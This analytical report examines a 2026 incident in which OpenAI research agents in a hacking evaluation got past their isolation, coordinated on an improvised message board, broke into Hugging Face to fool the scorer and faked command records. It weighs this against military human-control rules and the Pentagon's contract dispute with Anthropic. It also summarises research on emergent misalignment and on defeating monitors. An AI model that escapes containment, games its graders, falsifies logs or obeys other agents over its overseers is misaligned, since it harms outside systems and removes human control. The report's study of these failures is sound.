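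OpenAI thinks something similar happened with teamwork. It trains some models to divide a job among several agents, which talk to one another through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool began leaving notes for each other in shared systems, and training reinforced the habit. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from OpenAI's reading of old records. To test it, the company would have to retrain the model without the teamwork.

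### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Experiments can show more directly how a habit spreads from one kind of task to another. In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which reproduced the result, reports that the model then misbehaved across a broad set of test questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody had trained the model to misbehave in general.

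*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that misalignment rose on all six of its tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception, 19.5 on truthfulness and 13.4 on general alignment. Deception may have risen most because giving someone flawed code without a warning is itself deceptive.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, models trained on wrong advice in other fields became more misaligned than models trained on flawed code, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This matters to anyone who trains a model on old staff reports or maintenance records, because subtle errors are the most likely to be missed when the data is checked.

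Some models are more vulnerable than others to misalignment from flawed training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested models from four families with eight open-ended questions, asked 30 times each, and found that alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code. However, earlier research cited in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found no effect in one mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B. Developers therefore can't assume they know whether a flaw in the data will spread to a model's wider behavior.

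An obvious remedy is to mix many good examples into the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained several models on insecure code mixed with examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions whatever the share of insecure code, but it gave misaligned answers when the instructions put it in a programming setting, and more of them as that share grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 followed the same pattern, so a tester who used only the standard questions would have passed all three models.

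Researchers deliberately introduced the fault in all these experiments. The Hugging Face case is messier, but its agents acquired their habits while a company was trying to build useful models.

### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Under the instructions, no other method would count. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products. It relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

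Some of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed during the incident were among those 198.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI-safety organization. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

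The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not for money or secrets. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the target programs. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on a search for ready-made solutions. Wijk and colleagues' account seems better supported, because they traced the messages in detail and many agents already believed that their task had no solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got the flags. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

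Better isolation would have prevented the intrusion, but isolation was not the only problem, because many agents recognized that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack in its chain of thought as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

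The agents had their own system of requests, approvals and vetoes, like a military staff's, but no person took part in it. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorized it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorization. In a different case, an agent announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless another agent vetoed it, then allowed about 40 seconds for replies.

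### What people noticed and what they stopped

People at OpenAI had several chances to step in before the attack. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first note asking other agents for help | No reported response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One team noticed |
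| June 27 | Probed the internal research network | Staff investigated an alert, traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded an internal service that some of them had taken over | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and regained internet access | No reported response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
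| July 19–20 | Took over part of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff followed up an alert, linked the agents to Hugging Face and stopped ExploitGym |

On June 27, the on-call staff used their judgment and let the run continue. They had an alert, knew which evaluation had caused it and had found the message board. They let it continue probably because agents probing computers looked normal in a test of hacking. Little of what they had learned seems to have reached the right people. When the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the message board meant.

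Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasizes these missed signals, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI was unaware of the hacking while it was happening. Both criticisms are fair. Agents that should have had no internet access were using the internet, which was a clear warning even allowing for hindsight, which makes the signals look clearer now, as it did after the Patriot shootdowns.

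The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack itself, cutting off the agents' access by July 13. Three days later it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on July 20, nine days after the break-in began. It did not stop all training and use of the research model until July 25, and on July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

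OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve those monitors.

The agents acted outside anyone's control for about two weeks. Regaining control was difficult but possible, and staff could stop the evaluation within a day or so once they knew what was happening. The incident was therefore milder than the cases that most worry AI-safety researchers. It was still more serious than an ordinary malfunction, because by July 19 agents had administrator access to the cluster that supported OpenAI's test machines. An agent trying to stay running might have used that access to make itself harder to stop.

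### A map of the controls

Nobody at OpenAI faced a decision about the use of force. A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would not have applied, because as far as OpenAI knew, the agents were attacking only practice programs.

OpenAI could in theory have required a person to approve each agent's actions. That person would have had to know that the message board existed, and the board alone carried nine or ten messages and files a minute, many of them dense strings of abbreviations. Reading them all at ten seconds each would have taken one person more than 190 hours.

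The table shows where the rules on human judgment apply in the life of an AI system.

| Stage | The OpenAI case | Rules on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Rewards reinforced cheating and unauthorized teamwork | The Pentagon's principles ask for auditable records, not for approval of what a developer rewards |
| Testing | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of weapons |
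| Internal use | A small number of OpenAI researchers used the model | None specific to this stage |
| Fielding | OpenAI never intended to release the model | Senior officials review new autonomous weapons |
| Use | None | People exercise judgment over force, approve targets and decide on nuclear launches |

Most of the rules apply in the last two rows, but everything that went wrong in this case belongs in the first two. The rules are based on how most weapons become dangerous. An untested missile can explode in the factory, but it can't launch itself at a target elsewhere. An AI agent with access to a computer can do harm as soon as someone runs it, even during a test of whether it is safe. METR made this point in a January 2025 post, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

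Directive 3000.09 would not have covered ExploitGym even if the Pentagon had run it, because the directive leaves out cyberspace capabilities.

### Would a test before fielding find a learned goal?

Defenders of the directive can fairly point out that, besides human judgment over the use of force, it requires realistic testing and a senior review before an autonomous weapon enters service. If the Pentagon applied similar rules to all its AI, it might catch bad behavior before a system reached a unit.

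Testing would often catch such a flaw in a narrow system. The loitering munition that had learned to look for muddy tracks would fail visibly as soon as testers showed it a launcher without muddy tracks.

The OpenAI case is also somewhat encouraging. A test, ExploitGym, brought out the behaviour, and the agents rarely seemed to be hiding it from people. They wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and mostly aimed to deceive the automatic scorer. A tester who had read a few of the right transcripts in June could have learned a great deal.

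Those transcripts are hard to find because fewer than one in ten of the agents ever used the message board. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason. An agent working alone would have found no messages to answer. Testers who gave 20 agents solvable tasks and an hour each might have seen nothing wrong. To find the behavior, they would have had to include impossible tasks, let the agents work for days, and run many copies at once, under much stronger isolation than OpenAI had.

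The setting also affects how often a model misbehaves. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked outside systems during ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products, the rate could fall to less than a hundredth of what it was in the bare research setup. This makes the model safer, but it also makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to find. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs in the bare setup and 0.1 percent in the public one. Testers who run the public version 500 times have about a 61 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If an army then runs that version 100,000 times, it should expect about 100 incidents.

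*Conditional misalignment* points to the same weakness, since a tester had to know to try a programming setting. Testing is even harder when a model can tell that it is being tested.

Testers may also be unable to trust their records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts examined contained such fakes, although all those found were small and obvious trials. OpenAI's technical report states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that finally reached its graders and monitors. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI is referring to a different set of logs or to attempts to erase the record completely. It is safer for a weapons tester to assume that an agent with enough access can alter its own record, so the record should come from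 equipment that the agent can't reach.

Testing before fielding therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. It is good at finding faults that appear reliably under conditions the testers can predict. A learned goal may affect behavior only under conditions that nobody thought of, which in the OpenAI case included the presence of hundreds of other agents.

### What changed after the intrusion

OpenAI's most visible response was to pause reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its findings on August 26, but it restarted the run two days later, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. A pause prevents a model from learning new bad habits and gives engineers time to repair the systems around it. Because a pause doesn't correct the habits existing models already have, its value depends on what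 the company does in the meantime.

OpenAI said it would use the time to run smaller training experiments, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. A safety case is a stricter version of this idea. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run in a particular setting. A safety case for the July evaluations would have had to claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet. OpenAI's records from May contradicted that claim, so a reviewer who asked for the evidence might have stopped the evaluations before they began. But the reviewer would have needed access to those records, and the people who restarted the evaluations on July 7 apparently did not have all the relevant information.

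OpenAI also introduced new graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward agents for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely. In the 1,000-task programming example, this would give an honest model a way to earn points on the 200 impossible tasks. OpenAI is also training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorized sources, such as the agent that posted "GO". These changes address the cause more directly than any other remedy, but they depend on graders that can distinguish an honest report of failure from giving up on a solvable task. If the graders can't, a model might learn to call hard tasks impossible.

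OpenAI now requires software to read the chains of thought of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. For models of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, the rule also covers ordinary use with tools. A severe alert summons staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also building a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert. These arrangements resemble human supervision of a weapon, but with a useful difference in what happens when the human does nothing, since a Patriot battery in automatic mode fires unless its operator objects, while OpenAI's planned system would stop the evaluation.

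A stop of this kind is much easier to accept in a laboratory than in a war, because halting an evaluation by mistake wastes some time and computing power, while halting a missile battery by mistake could get people killed. OpenAI would also need to keep false alarms rare, since staff who receive 30 in a night will be tempted to dismiss the next one quickly. The arrangement also depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. The July agents did so very openly, but OpenAI later found that Astra's chain of thought was less informative about misbehaviour than Sol's.

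Outside researchers have found weaknesses in the monitors. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same outcome. This is a good argument for outside testing, because the companies had presumably looked for such weaknesses themselves.

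METR has proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of misbehaviour and examine the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report and published the reviews on October 20 and November 5.

The investigation of the July intrusion shows how much outside investigators depend on the company. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from free use of its models. OpenAI was unusually generous in sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, though most were missing a little of the agent's activity. It also chose the period they could examine, and their scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.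 They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although some of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Sol made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It once described an agent's malicious change to a Hugging Face program without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. They found no sign that Sol had lied to them, but said they might not have been able to tell.

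In its August post, OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" and wrote that companies must ensure their systems "always remain under meaningful human control". Campaigners against autonomous weapons have used the phrase "meaningful human control" since 2013, and OpenAI did not define it either. Its new rules do give the phrase some meaning by specifying, among other things, who can stop a run, who must approve restarting it and how long staff may take to decide. But OpenAI wrote those rules for itself and can change them. A customer such as the Pentagon could ask for similar commitments in a contract.

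## Human-control terms in AI companies' Pentagon contracts

So far, the Pentagon has used its contracts mainly to remove limits that AI companies had set. Unlike a missile, a general-purpose language model usually comes with a usage policy that lists what the customer agrees not to do with it. Such a policy can require a human in the loop where neither the law nor Directive 3000.09 does. In early 2026, this led to a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over human control of weapons.

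### Anthropic's terms before the dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin listed these facts as undisputed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

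Anthropic supplies separate models, called Claude Gov, for national security work. By January 2026, their usage policy was looser than the public one, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the models. Claude Gov's monitoring software gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores.

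The weapons limit was also fairly narrow. Anthropic's chief executive, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". He called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and listed operational planning among Claude's existing uses. An officer could probably have spent 20 seconds approving each target on a list made by Claude without breaking this limit.

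### The break in February 2026

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On January 9, Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

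Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Amodei. By Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei denied wanting any part in operational decisions and said the two limits concerned broad areas of use. A limit agreed in advance is different from a veto over a particular strike, but it might have the same effect on a commander who urgently needed an exception.

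Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He pointed out that Hegseth was threatening both to label Anthropic a security risk and to treat Claude as essential to national security.

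The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. His formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4, Michael was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language, writing "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

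### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims to share Anthropic's two limits, adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, and argues that its agreement protects them better than Anthropic's did.

OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows its system to be used for "all lawful purposes", but bars it from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". However, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 lets senior officials approve weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, and it is hard to see which policy would then require human control of those attacks. The clause may therefore add nothing to what the Pentagon's own rules already prohibit.

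OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The model runs only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a drone's onboard computer. OpenAI keeps control of the protective software around the model, including classifiers that check for forbidden uses, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearances to work with the government. The company argues that a cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on board. This argument is convincing for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a drone that stays in contact could receive its targets from a model on a distant server.

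A classifier might not detect whether a person reviews the model's output. If someone asks the model to rank 40 vehicles by military value, the list could go to an analyst who checks every vehicle or straight to a group of armed drones. The request would look the same in both cases, so OpenAI's staff would have to know where the list went to tell them apart.

The surveillance terms seem to add more to existing law. On March 2, OpenAI published new wording that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with data bought from private companies. Amodei had complained that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant. If the new wording means what it appears to, OpenAI obtained a limit stricter than the law on one of the two subjects in Anthropic's dispute.

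In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He later apologized for the message's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views. OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk and asked officials to offer other AI companies the same terms.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It mainly objected to a supplier setting the limits. The military already has to follow the law and its own directives, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

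The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, makes a more careful version of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict an important technology creates a risk for military operations even if it has no wish to sabotage them. The argument is serious because voters can replace a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that bought models from five companies might have to follow five lists of forbidden uses.

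Amodei accepts that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but he objects that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He says Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability and the Pentagon did not accept. The company that trained a model is well placed to know how it fails. But the Pentagon could test a particular weapon itself, and Directive 3000.09 requires it to do so before fielding one.

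The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use, so the dispute was mostly about whether it should have to ask Anthropic before changing those plans.

### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company sued in two courts. Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case on August 27. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly insisting on contract terms did not fit that description. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

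Michael had warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

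On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant, because the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

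The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which, as Lin notes, had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in combat. Still, the Pentagon reasonably worries that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation.

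The unreliability of AI supported arguments on both sides. Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. At a May hearing, two of the appeals judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools, together with the government's distrust of the supplier, was enough to justify excluding Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

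Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures.

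### What a contract adds to the directive

| | Directive 3000.09 | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Pentagon alone | Both parties | Both parties, though changes in Pentagon policy may alter its effect |
| Who can observe a breach | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The Pentagon and, in part, OpenAI |
| What it governs | The design, testing and use of weapons | Use of the model | Use of the model and the protective software around it |

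The main advantage of a contract over the directive is that the Pentagon can't rewrite it alone. OpenAI claims that its agreement holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two signed it, even if these later change. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) compares the published wording with Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contract law, and concludes that the claim appears to be wrong. The wording cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 only in a sentence about testing, while the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. If the Pentagon relaxes its policy in the revision that Trump ordered in June, the clause may become weaker too.

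The Pentagon can also avoid a contract term by changing suppliers, as it did with Anthropic. Before the courts intervened, Anthropic feared losing between half and all of its revenue from defense-related customers. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals court's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Other suppliers may well decide that a limit on autonomous weapons isn't worth that risk. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government violated the terms, but it would first have to discover the violation and be willing to give up the business.

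A limit on how the Pentagon uses a model does not change how the model behaves. If a misaligned agent copied itself out of a military supply network, nobody would have broken a rule about autonomous weapons. A developer can reduce that danger by training the model differently or monitoring it, but the September ruling makes this legally awkward. For example, a company might train its model to stop and ask a person before deleting many files. If the Pentagon had not agreed to this and thought the pause could delay an operation, officials might cite the ruling to exclude the model. They would have a much weaker case if the contract required the behaviour.

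OpenAI's control over its protective software raises a similar problem. The company could use the software to block a misbehaving model, which might be valuable in an emergency, but that ability is close to the power over operations that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had. A contract could instead give Pentagon officials the means to shut the model down and require OpenAI to tell them about any dangerous behaviour it discovers. The contract language OpenAI has published includes neither provision.
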